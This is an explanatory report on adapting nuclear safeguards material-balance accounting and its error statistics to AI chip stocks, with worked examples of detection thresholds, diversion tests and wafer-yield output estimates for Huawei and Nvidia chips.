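# Material balance accounting for AI chips: reconciling production, trade and attrition records

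## The balance equation and the records that feed it

Material balance accounting is a method for checking whether anything is missing from a stock. The accountant takes the quantity on hand at the start of a period, adds everything that came in, subtracts everything that went out, and compares the result with a physical count at the end. Many industries use it for fuel, chemicals or cash. The most developed form comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons.

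The same arithmetic works for AI chips. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a packaged processor built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Because developers use thousands of these chips at once to train a leading AI model, and few factories can make them, several researchers have suggested that countries which agree to limit AI development should keep accounts of their chips and let others check the accounts. The method could also help governments that restrict chip exports estimate how many chips have got past the restrictions.

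### One chip, from wafer to scrap

The numbers in a chip balance come from records that companies and officials keep for their own purposes, and no single office holds them all.

A chip begins as one of dozens of identical circuits that a fabrication plant (fab) prints on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The fab tracks its wafers in numbered lots and logs how many it starts and finishes. Test machines then probe each circuit and store a map of the positions that work, and a saw cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. At this stage, the only records of a future accelerator are its lot number and its position on the map.

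A packaging plant mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which every AI chip needs, and joins them into one package. Some packages hold more than one processor die; the Ascend 910C has two. The plant logs the dies and memory stacks it received, the packages it assembled and the packages that passed the final test. A chip enters the balance at this stage, because a finished package is the first object that fits the definition of an AI chip. Unpackaged dies are not part of the book stock, although they may matter a great deal to next year's output. If a die crosses a border before packaging, the country that packages it records the output.

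The package next goes onto a circuit board with a serial number. The chip company issues an invoice and later reports the revenue, combined with revenue from many other products. A server maker builds the boards into servers, often eight to a machine, and lists the parts. If the server crosses a border, customs officers in both countries receive a declaration with a tariff code, a weight and a value. The code usually covers other products, and the declaration need not mention the accelerators inside the server. At the data centre, the operator enters the server in an asset register, and management software can read an electronic identifier from each chip while it runs.

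When a chip fails, a technician pulls the board and usually sends it back to the supplier, which logs the return and then repairs the board, replaces it or writes it off. When a chip reaches the end of its working life, its owner may sell it, store it or hand it to a recycler. The recycler may issue a destruction certificate with serial numbers, or only a weighbridge ticket for a tonne of mixed boards.

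Both the units and the identifiers change along the supply chain. Records may count wafers, dies, packages or servers, or give values in dollars or weights in kilograms. A manufacturer can often connect a wafer position to a board's serial number, but an analyst who has only customs data and company accounts cannot. Repair can also change the serial number associated with a chip, because a workshop may move a good package from a broken board to a sound one.

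Baker (2023) follows much the same path in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looking for places where a state could cheat. The state could declare its chip-making machines honestly but understate their output, run undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build a secret fab. Further along, it could take chips out of a data centre or warehouse, divert them in transit, or falsely report that a facility had melted chips it had kept. Each method falsifies a different record, so an accountant has to assess each term of the balance separately.

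### The equation

For one country over one period, the balance is:

Book stock = opening stock + domestic output + imports − exports − irreparable failures − scrapping − verified destruction

Balance gap = book stock − counted stock

The counted stock is the number of chips that inspectors find by physical or verified electronic count. A positive gap means that chips are missing, as in nuclear accounting. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of the increases, Y the sum of the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. A negative MUF is a gain.

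In an invented example, a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes 400,000 and imports 300,000. It exports 50,000, loses 30,000 to irreparable failure, scraps 15,000 and destroys 5,000 in front of foreign witnesses. Its book stock is therefore 1,600,000. If inspectors count 1,580,000, the gap is 20,000. Whether that is alarming depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the gap that would result from errors in the records and the count alone.

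The closing count also becomes the opening stock of the next period. If inspectors count 10,000 chips too many this December, this year's gap will be 10,000 too low and next year's 10,000 too high. Adding up the gaps over several periods cancels these errors, which is one reason to do it. The IAEA does this too, and calls the total cumulative MUF.

The three domestic removals can overlap. A chip can fail beyond repair, go to a scrapyard and then be shredded in front of an inspector, and it could be subtracted three times by mistake. The accounts should subtract each chip once, under one heading. If a workshop later revives a chip that its owner had written off, the accounts need an entry to add it back. Nuclear accounts have such an entry for material that returns from "retained waste", which is material that the operator cannot recover for the time being and keeps in storage.

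A chip stays in a country's stock when its owner switches it off, puts it in a warehouse, sells it to another firm in the same country or writes its value down to zero in its financial accounts. The balance covers only whether chips exist and which country they are in. An idle H100 can be running again within days, and if idle chips dropped out of the books, a government could keep a secret reserve by declaring its chips mothballed.

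Broken chips are harder to account for, and conventions differ. The IAEA keeps retained waste under safeguards but removes it from the inventory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes a different rule in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would count all broken, defective and surplus chips as working until an international body certifies their destruction. Under that rule, the equation would have no failure or scrapping terms, and chips would leave the inventory only through export or verified destruction. The equation above keeps failure and scrapping separate from verified destruction because most chip losses in today's records had no witness.

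The balance works best with a separate ledger for each chip model, similar to how nuclear accountants track plutonium and uranium separately. To get total computing power, an analyst can then convert the results into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's rated speed as a multiple of one H100's. Converting before balancing each ledger would allow a surplus of weak chips to cancel a shortage of strong ones.

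### Items and bulk material

Nuclear accountants distinguish between items and bulk material. Items, according to the IAEA, are individually identifiable units such as fuel assemblies. Inspectors count them, verify their identities and check them for tampering. Bulk material is loose, such as a liquid, gas or powder, and the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse it, with some error at each step.

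According to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry that draws on an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary, the gap should be zero in an area that holds only items. Any other value points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, and should be investigated. In an area that handles bulk material, the entry treats a non-zero gap as normal because of measurement uncertainty and the nature of the processing.

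A national chip balance need not come out at exactly zero, and a gap of one chip does not necessarily deserve an inquiry, even though chips appear to be discrete items. They are solid, carry serial numbers, and do not evaporate or stick to the inside of pipes.

That conclusion holds for a single data centre with a complete list of serial numbers, but not for a country whose balance consists of estimates. The IAEA's definition of bulk material includes "a large number of small units" that accountants do not identify one by one, such as fuel pellets. Pellets are as solid and countable as chips, but they are classed as bulk material because of how people keep their records.

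When an analyst derives output from wafer counts and an assumed yield, imports from customs values and an assumed price, and failures from an assumed annual rate, every term in the national chip balance has an error. These errors combine, so the balance will almost always show a gap, even if every chip is where it should be. The analyst also loses the most useful feature of item accounting, the ability to identify which board is missing from which rack by its serial number. An estimated balance can show at most that, say, 20,000 chips may be unaccounted for somewhere.

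Both methods can be used in one country. Nuclear inspectors often split a plant into several material balance areas so that they can account for finished fuel assemblies as items and powder in bulk. They can also group many small holders into one "catch-all" area. A chip accountant could likewise check each large data centre against its own register and estimate only the remainder (distributors' stock, universities, small firms and second-hand dealers). The size of that remainder would largely determine the smallest diversion the national balance could reveal.

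Item accounting by serial number assumes that each label stays on the same object, but a label on a circuit board is easy to move or copy. An electronic identity is more secure. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some chips, including the H100, contain a private cryptographic key that the chip could use to prove its identity. If a state extracted the key, another device could impersonate the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would resist extraction by the most capable governments.

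### Hidden stock and a balance that closes

If a smuggler brings a chip into a country without declaring it and installs it in a building that no inspector visits, the chip appears in neither the books nor the physical count, so the gap between them does not change.

A little algebra shows how general this is. Let T be the true number of chips in the country. The books omit N of these chips, and they also contain G entries for chips that have left the country or no longer exist. Inspectors miss H chips in their count and count none twice. Then the book stock is T − N + G and the counted stock is T − H, so

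Gap = H + G − N

The gap therefore measures hidden stock only when G and N are both small. If H and N grow together, the gap can stay at zero for years while the hidden stock rises. A few cases, each for one chip:

| What happens | Change in book stock | Change in counted stock | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves it from a counted to a secret site at home | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Someone smuggles it out of the country | 0 | −1 | +1 |
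| The owner scraps it and keeps no record | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| A smuggler brings it in and a declared data centre installs it | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| The owner reports a working chip as dead and leaves it in its rack | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The owner reports a working chip as dead and moves it to a secret site | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A smuggler brings it in and hides it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An innocent disposal that goes unrecorded has the same effect on the balance as a theft. A negative gap is also a concern because it can mean that undeclared chips are entering the country, and those that arrive at counted sites can offset real losses elsewhere.

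Opening stock has the same weakness. If somebody hid chips before the first declaration, those chips are missing from both the books and the first count, so every later balance can close without them.

Nuclear safeguards had this problem. Under the standard agreements for states without nuclear weapons, inspectors could check declared material closely but had little power to look for undeclared sites. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. In three of them, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason, and in Iraq the inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The agency's routine procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four. The agreements also left uranium mines and mills out of the accounts, so nobody could assume that the accounts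 covered all of a state's uranium.

Comparing balances across borders can reveal smuggled chips. If a chip left the exporting country without a declaration, it is still in that country's book stock but absent from its count, so the gap appears there. If it went legally to a third country and then disappeared, the gap appears in the third country's balance. The IAEA does a version of this comparison, called transit matching. It pairs each shipment that one area reports with the receipt that another reports, and sends member states the results twice a year.

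Trade data only help if somebody counts the stock in the countries that chips pass through. Even perfect national balances would miss chips that factories made in secret and chips written off through false reports of failure or destruction. Monitoring production at factories and witnessing destruction cover those two cases, and trade data cannot replace them.

### Proposals for chip accounts

In an appendix, Baker describes a detailed scheme in which states would report every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation, with its location, specifications and unique identifier, along with the machines that make such chips. Chips would be allowed only at production sites, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from a site's list and ask to see those chips. Sites might have to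 keep each chip for a minimum period, since otherwise an operator could always claim that the requested chips had just left. The accounts would support checks on rules about training large AI models. Baker calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion" and meant it to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could work.

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments first account for nearly all AI chips and then verify that those chips are doing something permitted, which would leave little room for a secret training project. They prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres because tens of thousands of data centres exist and few hold AI chips, separate sites may soon be able to train a model together, and new cutting-edge chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication facilities. Their proposal is weakest on chips that already exist. They estimated that there were millions and knew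 of no central tracking, so the opening term of the balance equation would rest on self-declaration, sales records and intelligence work.

The MIRI draft is the most specific. It would require each country to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days of the draft's entry into force, and to update it at least every 90 days. The register would include locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers where available. Any transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval. The draft's purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligent AI until it is safe to continue, a far more ambitious goal than export control and one that no government has adopted.

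Scher and colleagues argue that finding old chips will still matter even if new production soon dwarfs the existing stock, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. That seems right if the worry is one secret project of a given size, but the argument weakens as old chips fail or become too slow to justify the cost of their electricity. Scher and colleagues also estimate, without giving a derivation, that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is too wide to use as a term in the balance equation.

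The plan includes a rough material balance. Authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that owners had declared. Some chips would be missing from the register even if nobody had broken a rule, because the draft allows holdings of up to 16 H100e to go unregistered. A country would have to estimate these legal small holdings before it could interpret the difference.

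## How large a gap error alone can produce

When the terms of a chip balance are estimates, an accountant has to work out how large a gap honest errors could produce before treating any gap as a sign of missing chips. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem with plutonium solutions and uranium powder, and their statistical theory applies to chips with few changes.

As an example, the table gives one year of records for an invented country, in thousands of chips. Each error is one standard deviation, so the true figure should lie within that distance of the record about two-thirds of the time.

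| Term | Record | Error | Error squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 10 | 100 | 3% |
| Domestic output | 1,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 64% |
| Imports | 300 | 15 | 225 | 6% |
| Exports | 400 | 12 | 144 | 4% |
| Attrition | 60 | 30 | 900 | 23% |
| Counted stock | 1,320 | 6.6 | 44 | 1% |

In thousands of chips, the book stock is 500 + 1,000 + 300 − 400 − 60 = 1,340. Inspectors counted 1,320, so the gap is 20,000 chips.

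### Adding up the errors

Each figure in the records equals the true number plus an error. The gap adds and subtracts the figures, so it adds and subtracts their errors too:

Error in gap = opening error + output error + import error − export error − attrition error − count error

Sigma squared, which statisticians call the variance of the gap, is the average value of this expression squared. Multiplying it out gives each error times itself, which averages to that term's own variance, and each error times every other error, which averages to a covariance. The result is:

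Sigma² = sum of the six variances + 2 × covariances between terms with the same sign − 2 × covariances between terms with opposite signs

The variances are all positive, even for terms that the balance subtracts, so an uncertain export figure widens the spread of the gap as much as an equally uncertain import figure does. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero and the variances in the table add up to about 3,913. Sigma is the square root, about 63. That is roughly half the plain sum of the errors (124), because independent errors partly cancel.

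Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight. Knowing the country's attrition exactly would reduce sigma only from 63,000 to 55,000 chips. Better import and export figures would barely reduce sigma while the output figure is uncertain by 50,000 chips.

Covariances can raise or lower sigma. If an analyst estimates both output and imports by dividing sales values by the same assumed price, a price that is too low makes both figures too high. The errors add together, so sigma rises to about 74. If imports and exports share the assumed price instead, their errors largely cancel and sigma falls to about 60.

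The opening and closing counts often share an error as well. If inspectors miss the same 0.5% of chips each time, the opening count is 2,500 too low and the closing count 6,600 too low. The two errors partly cancel, leaving an error of 4,100 in the gap. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a nuclear accounting program, includes this cancellation in its derivation, but the program omits it. The developers preferred the more cautious figure, which is also closer to common practice.

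A gap is hard to interpret without a sigma. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It assumes that much of the remainder is also traceable and treats the last million or so as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If the production figure were as uncertain as the invented country's (5%), its error alone would be about a million chips, so the true size of that last group could be near zero or near two million.

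### Errors that average out and errors that pile up

The IAEA separates random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which stay the same over a series of measurements. Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones.

If an accountant adds up n figures with independent errors of typical size s, the variances add to n × s², so the typical error in the total is s × √n. If every figure contains the same error s, the total is wrong by n × s.

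Suppose the invented country made its million chips from 20,000 wafers, at an average of 50 working chips each. If the yield of single wafers varies randomly by 10 chips either way, the error in the total is 10 × √20,000, or about 1,400 chips. If the analyst's average yield is wrong by 2.5 chips per wafer, the total is wrong by 50,000. Nearly all of the country's output error must therefore be systematic, and collecting data on more wafers would not help unless somebody also checked the assumed yield. An assumed failure rate that is slightly wrong for every chip in service also causes a systematic error, which data on more chips would not reduce unless somebody checked the rate itself.

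Error accumulates over time as it does over the number of wafers. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) modelled a reprocessing plant that handles ten tonnes of plutonium a year, with a balance every five working days and no recalibration of the instruments. Sigma was 4 kg for one balance and 154 kg over 60 balances, about 1% of the plutonium that had passed through. Recalibrating after every balance would have reduced the 60-balance figure to about 21 kg.

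That is less than 4 × √60, which is about 31, because the errors in the 59 counts in between cancel.

A chip accountant could also recalibrate the assumed yield by counting the entire output of a few wafer lots, from first processing step to final test. The IAEA calls the error that remains after recalibration residual bias. If yearly audits make each year's error independent of the previous year's, the error in the total will grow with the square root of the number of years.

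### Setting the alarm

To judge a gap, the accountant first assumes that no chips are missing and asks how often errors alone would produce a gap at least as large. If the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the answer depends only on the gap divided by sigma. In the invented country that is 20 ÷ 63, or 0.32. Errors alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of years, so it is no reason to suspect anyone.

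A small gap also does not rule out diversion. Under the IAEA's definition of confidence limits, the true loss lies within two sigma of the measured gap with about 95% confidence. Here that range is −105,000 to +145,000 chips. A country that had diverted 100,000 chips would show a gap of 20,000 or less about one year in ten.

If the accountant accepts one false alarm for every twenty years without diversion, the alarm threshold is 1.645 sigma, or about 103,000 chips.

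When somebody diverts chips, the bell curve of possible gaps keeps its width and moves to the right by the number of chips taken. Avenhaus and colleagues give the chance of an alarm as:

Detection probability = Φ(M ÷ sigma − z)

M is the amount diverted, z is the threshold in multiples of sigma, and Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. For a diversion of 100,000 chips, the value in the brackets is 1.6 − 1.645, just below zero, so the detection probability is about 48%. For a diversion equal to the threshold, it is 50%.

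A diversion M has to be 3.29 times sigma, or about 206,000 chips, to be caught 95% of the time. In the plutonium plant, where sigma for one balance was 4 kg, the same rule gives 13.2 kg. A diversion of about 6.6 kg would have a 50% chance of being detected (the 1985 report prints 1.8, apparently in error).

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Threshold, in sigmas | Threshold, in chips | False alarms | Chance of catching 100,000 | Diversion caught 95% of the time |
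|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 53,000 | 20% | 78% | 156,000 |
| 1.645 | 103,000 | 5% | 48% | 206,000 |
| 2.33 | 146,000 | 1% | 23% | 248,000 |
| 3 | 188,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 291,000 |

Which row to choose depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed diversion would do. After a false alarm, inspectors spend time on an honest country, and a rival government may accuse it in public. At a rate of 5%, a body that checked 30 honest countries every year would expect one or two false alarms a year, and a single honest country would have a 40% chance of at least one in ten years. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of false alarms its inspectors must pursue. A missed diversion may be far worse if the chips end up in a secret training project, and a treaty body with inexpensive, discreet ways of following up alarms could accept more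 false ones.

The test above detects only missing chips. Testing for negative gaps as well, at a total false-alarm rate of 5%, raises the threshold to 1.96 sigma and lowers the chance of detecting a diversion of 100,000 chips to 36%.

Inspectors set the threshold in multiples of sigma because a fixed number of chips would treat countries unequally. With an alarm at 50,000 chips, the invented country would trigger a false alarm in about 21% of years, while a country with a sigma of 15,000 would almost never trigger one.

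The drawback is that poor records raise the threshold, so a government could hide more chips by keeping its failure logs vague. Nuclear inspectors limit this by comparing a plant's sigma with what good practice should achieve. The IAEA's standards range from 0.2% for enrichment plants to 25% for waste stores, with 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 4% for scrap stores. The invented country's sigma is about 4.7% of its book stock, close to the standard for scrap stores.

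Reducing sigma improves both columns of the table, which changing the threshold cannot do. Suppose the country's factories hand over the serial numbers of finished chips, and the error in output falls from 50,000 to 5,000. Sigma then falls to about 38,000 and the 5% threshold to about 62,000. The chance of catching a diversion of 100,000 rises from 48% to 84%, and the size of diversion that would be caught 95% of the time falls to about 125,000.

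Attrition is now the largest error. If a treaty required a 95% chance of catching 100,000 missing chips, sigma could be at most about 30,000, and the attrition error would also have to fall from 30,000 to just under 20,000. Negotiators could use this method to work out how accurate the records must be to detect the diversion they fear. Nuclear specialists began doing so in the early 1970s. In *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*, Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh charted the relationship between the two kinds of mistake, the critical mass, the number of periods and the variance of the gap.

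### Slow diversion

A diverter who knows the threshold can take a little every year. Suppose they remove 40,000 chips a year from the invented country, whose trade and production stay the same. The accountant adds up the yearly gaps and tests the total once at the end, with a 5% false-alarm rate. For simplicity, the errors in the first and last counts stay at 10,000 and 6,600.

| Years | Total diverted | Sigma if yearly errors are random | Chance of alarm | Sigma if yearly errors are systematic | Chance of alarm |
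|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 63,000 | 16% | 63,000 | 16% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 138,000 | 42% | 307,000 | 16% |
| 10 | 400,000 | 195,000 | 66% | 614,000 | 16% |

If the errors are random, the total taken by a steady theft grows faster than the standard deviation of the accumulated error, so the theft eventually becomes detectable. If the errors are systematic, both grow at the same rate, and ten years of records reveal no more than one year does. For example, a steady theft of 4% of output looks the same in the records as a yield assumption that is 4% too high.

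More frequent balances do not make slow losses easier to detect. Sandia National Laboratories explain that Avenhaus and Jaech proved that when nobody knows the pattern of a drawn-out loss, the most powerful test uses only the total for the whole period. Monthly balances therefore do not improve the odds of detecting such a loss within three months.

Dividing a country into smaller areas and testing each one also does not improve detection if the estimates are no better. Separate balances for large data centres are still worth having, because inspectors can replace estimates with lists of serial numbers there, and because the balances show where and when chips went missing.

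Sequential tests use frequent balances to raise an alarm earlier. A running-sum test compares the total gap so far with a threshold after every period and stops at the first crossing. Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be stricter. For two periods, Avenhaus and colleagues had to set the false-alarm rate of each comparison at 3.2% to keep the total at 5%. A loss that a single test at the end would detect 95% of the time triggered the running-sum test about 93% of the time.

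The running sum carries every past gap forward, which can be a weakness. Suppose five yearly gaps are 20, −45, 60, 70 and 55, in thousands. The running sum goes 20, −25, 35, 105, 160, and the negative second year hides part of the later rise. A CUSUM test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, subtracts a fixed allowance from each gap and resets to zero whenever the sum would turn negative, so an earlier surplus cannot offset a later loss. With an allowance of 30, it goes 0, 0, 30, 70, 95, rising from the third year, when the large gaps begin.

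A third approach adjusts each gap by subtracting what the earlier gaps would predict. If a systematic error has added 10,000 to every gap so far, the method learns to expect it and tests only what is new. Avenhaus and colleagues ran these tests on their model plant over 60 periods, with no recalibration and a total false-alarm rate of 5%. Their detection probabilities depended heavily on the pattern of the loss:

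| Loss of plutonium | Running sum | CUSUM | CUSUM on adjusted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg, spread over all 60 periods | 90% | 94% | 26% |
| 50 kg, spread over all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 kg, spread over periods 11 to 50 | 7% | 9% | 96% |
| 50 kg, in two bursts of six periods | 9% | 9% | over 99% |

The adjusted test is very good at detecting changes in the rate of loss. It detected a loss of 50 kg, a third of sigma for the whole 60 periods, as long as the loss began or ended during the monitored periods. When the thefts ran from the first period to the fortieth, the test usually gave no alarm until they stopped. When the loss never changed, the method treated it as a systematic error and adjusted for it. Only the tests on unadjusted gaps had much chance of detecting a constant loss, and the loss had to be about 500 kg.

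Avenhaus and colleagues concluded that no test is best against every pattern, and suggested running one of each kind. If each has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the combined rate cannot exceed 5%. They warned that running every available test would make the combined false-alarm rate too high. The adjusted test also requires exact knowledge of the variances and covariances, which a chip accountant probably won't have for years.

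Diversion of chips is most dangerous when it starts before the accounts do. If the first few balances all show chips missing, an analyst may decide that the assumed yield is too high and lower it until the gap disappears. If the cause was theft, the lower yield will also hide the theft in every later balance. Any correction to a yield or a failure rate should therefore rest on a separate measurement, such as a complete count of a few wafer lots.

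### Bell curves and known sigmas

The percentages above assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This is reasonable when a balance combines thousands of independent measurements of similar size, because their sum tends towards a normal distribution even if the individual measurements don't follow one. An IAEA technical manual still includes tests for normality and randomness alongside the tests on the gap itself.

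A national chip balance has six terms, and one or two of them dominate, so the distribution of possible gaps resembles that of the largest error. The uncertainty in many chip estimates is lopsided, because the true number cannot be below zero but can be several times higher than expected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). A bell curve centred on 140,000 fits that range poorly.

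The effect is worst at strict thresholds. In the invented country, attrition is the largest error once the factories have handed over serial numbers. If true attrition follows a lopsided (lognormal) distribution with the same average and spread as before, the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives about 6%, which hardly matters, but the one meant to give 1% gives more than 2%.

Sigma is also an estimate, though the IAEA notes that the usual practice is to treat it as the true value. If an analyst believes that the country's output error is 25,000 when it is really 50,000, the 5% threshold is about 74,000 instead of 103,000, and the real false-alarm rate is about 12%.

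Nuclear inspectors can check their error estimates against years of records in which a plant operator and an inspector measured the same items. Until comparable records exist for chips, an accountant should calculate the gap's significance under several plausible values of sigma and distrust any conclusion that depends on choosing one of them.

### False records

The tests on the model plant assumed that the operator's records were honest, but Avenhaus and colleagues said that in real safeguards somebody would have to verify them. One way to divert chips is to keep the records accurate and hope that the resulting gap looks like ordinary error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for), and the alarm threshold exists to catch it.

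The other way to hide a theft is to leave the stolen chips on the records, which makes the records false. A data centre's register would look complete until somebody checked the racks. Inspectors therefore check a random sample and scale up the differences they find to the whole site. The scaled-up total is called the D statistic, and subtracting it from the declared gap gives the inspectors' own estimate of the gap.

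*Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, reports that when records are false, random sampling increases the standard deviation of this estimate, and in some conditions its distribution is far from normal. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, 2,000 of which are gone, and inspectors ask to see 100 at random. Each chip they find missing adds 1,000 to the estimate, which can therefore only be a multiple of 1,000. In about 13% of such inspections, all 100 chips are present and the estimate is zero. Even one missing chip is a finding, whatever sigma is, because the listed serial numbers should exactly match those in the racks.

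The hardest falsehood to catch is a claim that working chips have failed, because the diverter can move those chips to a secret site without changing the gap. However many chips the diverter takes this way, the alarm sounds only 5% of the time, the same rate as in an honest country. "MUF tuners" is the IAEA's term for such entries, which are unverified losses, discards or corrections that an operator can use to set the gap to any value.

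The uncertainty in the failure rate limits how many chips a diverter can hide this way. In the invented country, an outside analyst expects 60,000 failures a year, with a standard deviation of 30,000. A test of the claimed failures alone would raise an alarm only above about 109,000, which is 1.645 standard deviations over the expected number. A country with exactly 60,000 real failures could therefore report about 49,000 false ones a year without raising an alarm.

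The accountant could use the independent estimate of 60,000 in the balance instead of the claim. The invented failures would then add 49,000 to the gap, which is less than half the alarm threshold of 103,000. Watching the claims over several years, as the IAEA does with suspected tuners, helps if the false claims start suddenly but not if the failure rate was inflated from the start.

Checking the claims directly works much better. The IAEA calculates the number of items to inspect as:

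n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones that inspectors want to catch, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose a country claims that 60,000 chips are dead, but 3,000 of them still work. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all 3,000, they need to examine only 60 chips. If 20,000 of the claims are false, nine chips are enough. The formula assumes that an inspector who examines a chip can always tell whether the claim is true.

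*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes this kind of random sampling, with outside checks on the location and owner of sampled chips from manufacture until destruction. It would work for claimed failures only if owners had to keep dead chips until an inspector had a chance to select them. If an owner says it has already shredded them without a witness, inspectors have nothing to sample, and an accountant should report those chips as a separate, unverified total beside the gap, since a diverter could have kept any number of them.

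## Factory records of wafers, dies, packages and memory

In the invented country above, a 5% error in domestic output accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variance of the gap. Outside estimates of real factories' output are far less certain. Published figures for the 2025 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. Analysts reach different totals because they multiply several uncertain numbers, and because a chip finished in 2025 may contain parts made a year or more earlier.

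### From wafers to chips

The calculation begins with the wafers that a fab starts processing in a period:

Good dies = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield

Finished chips = good dies ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Die yield is the share of a wafer's dies that work. Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that pass the final test. When a package fails, the good dies and memory in it are usually lost too.

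The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. For a die of A square millimetres on a 300-millimetre wafer, a common approximation is:

Dies per wafer = 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 665.61 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer. The same number appears in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

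CSIS also gives the other inputs for a Huawei example, mostly from unnamed industry sources. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes the dies to Huawei's design, and about 20% of them work fully, or 16 per wafer. The newer Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so 16 dies make eight packages. About 75% of packages survive assembly, so one wafer yields six finished 910Cs.

Nvidia's H200 contains a single die close to the largest that lithography machines can print. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts that limit at about 850 mm², which allows roughly 60 dies per wafer. Nvidia does not publish the H200's yield. The closest figure in CSIS's paper is from 2020, when about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies had no defects after the company moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that makes almost all leading AI chips. The H200 uses a later process and its yield may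 well be higher, but the older figure can illustrate the calculation.

| Per wafer | Huawei 910C | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 80 | 60 |
| Die yield | 20% | 41.5% |
| Good dies | 16 | 25 |
| Dies per package | 2 | 1 |
| Packages started | 8 | 25 |
| Packaging yield | 75% | not published, taken as 100% |
| Finished chips | 6 | 25 |
| Finished chips if die yield is ten points higher | 9 (+50%) | 31 (+24%) |

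Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s in early 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That would have taken about 10,000 wafers at 25 chips per wafer, or about 8,100 if the yield were ten percentage points higher.

A ten-point error in yield changes estimated output by 10 divided by the yield, so it matters most where yields are lowest. It changes the estimate by 50% at SMIC's 20% yield and by 12.5% at an 80% yield. An analyst would have to know SMIC's yield to within one percentage point to hold the error in output to the invented country's 5%. A ten-point error in the 910C's packaging yield changes estimated output by about 13%.

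When the inputs have small independent errors, the squares of their percentage errors add up to the square of the output's percentage error. Suppose an analyst knows the number of wafers used for Ascend dies to within 20%, the die yield to within 25% (a central estimate of 20%, with a range of 15% to 25%) and the packaging yield to within 10%. The error in output is then √(20² + 25² + 10²), or about 34%. For a company making 300,000 chips a year, production alone would contribute a sigma of about 100,000 chips.

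The number of wafers used for Ascend dies is hard to estimate. CSIS reported that SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and aimed for 50,000 by the end of 2025. If all 50,000 went to the 910C, they would yield 300,000 finished chips a month. CSIS thought such an allocation unlikely, because Huawei and SMIC's other customers need the same production lines for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment.

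Factory capacity can also move between companies when they resell tools. According to CSIS's sources, two other Chinese chipmakers bought American tools for less advanced production, left some unused and then sold them to SMIC. An analyst who assigned those tools to their original buyers would have underestimated SMIC's capacity.

### What counts as a good die

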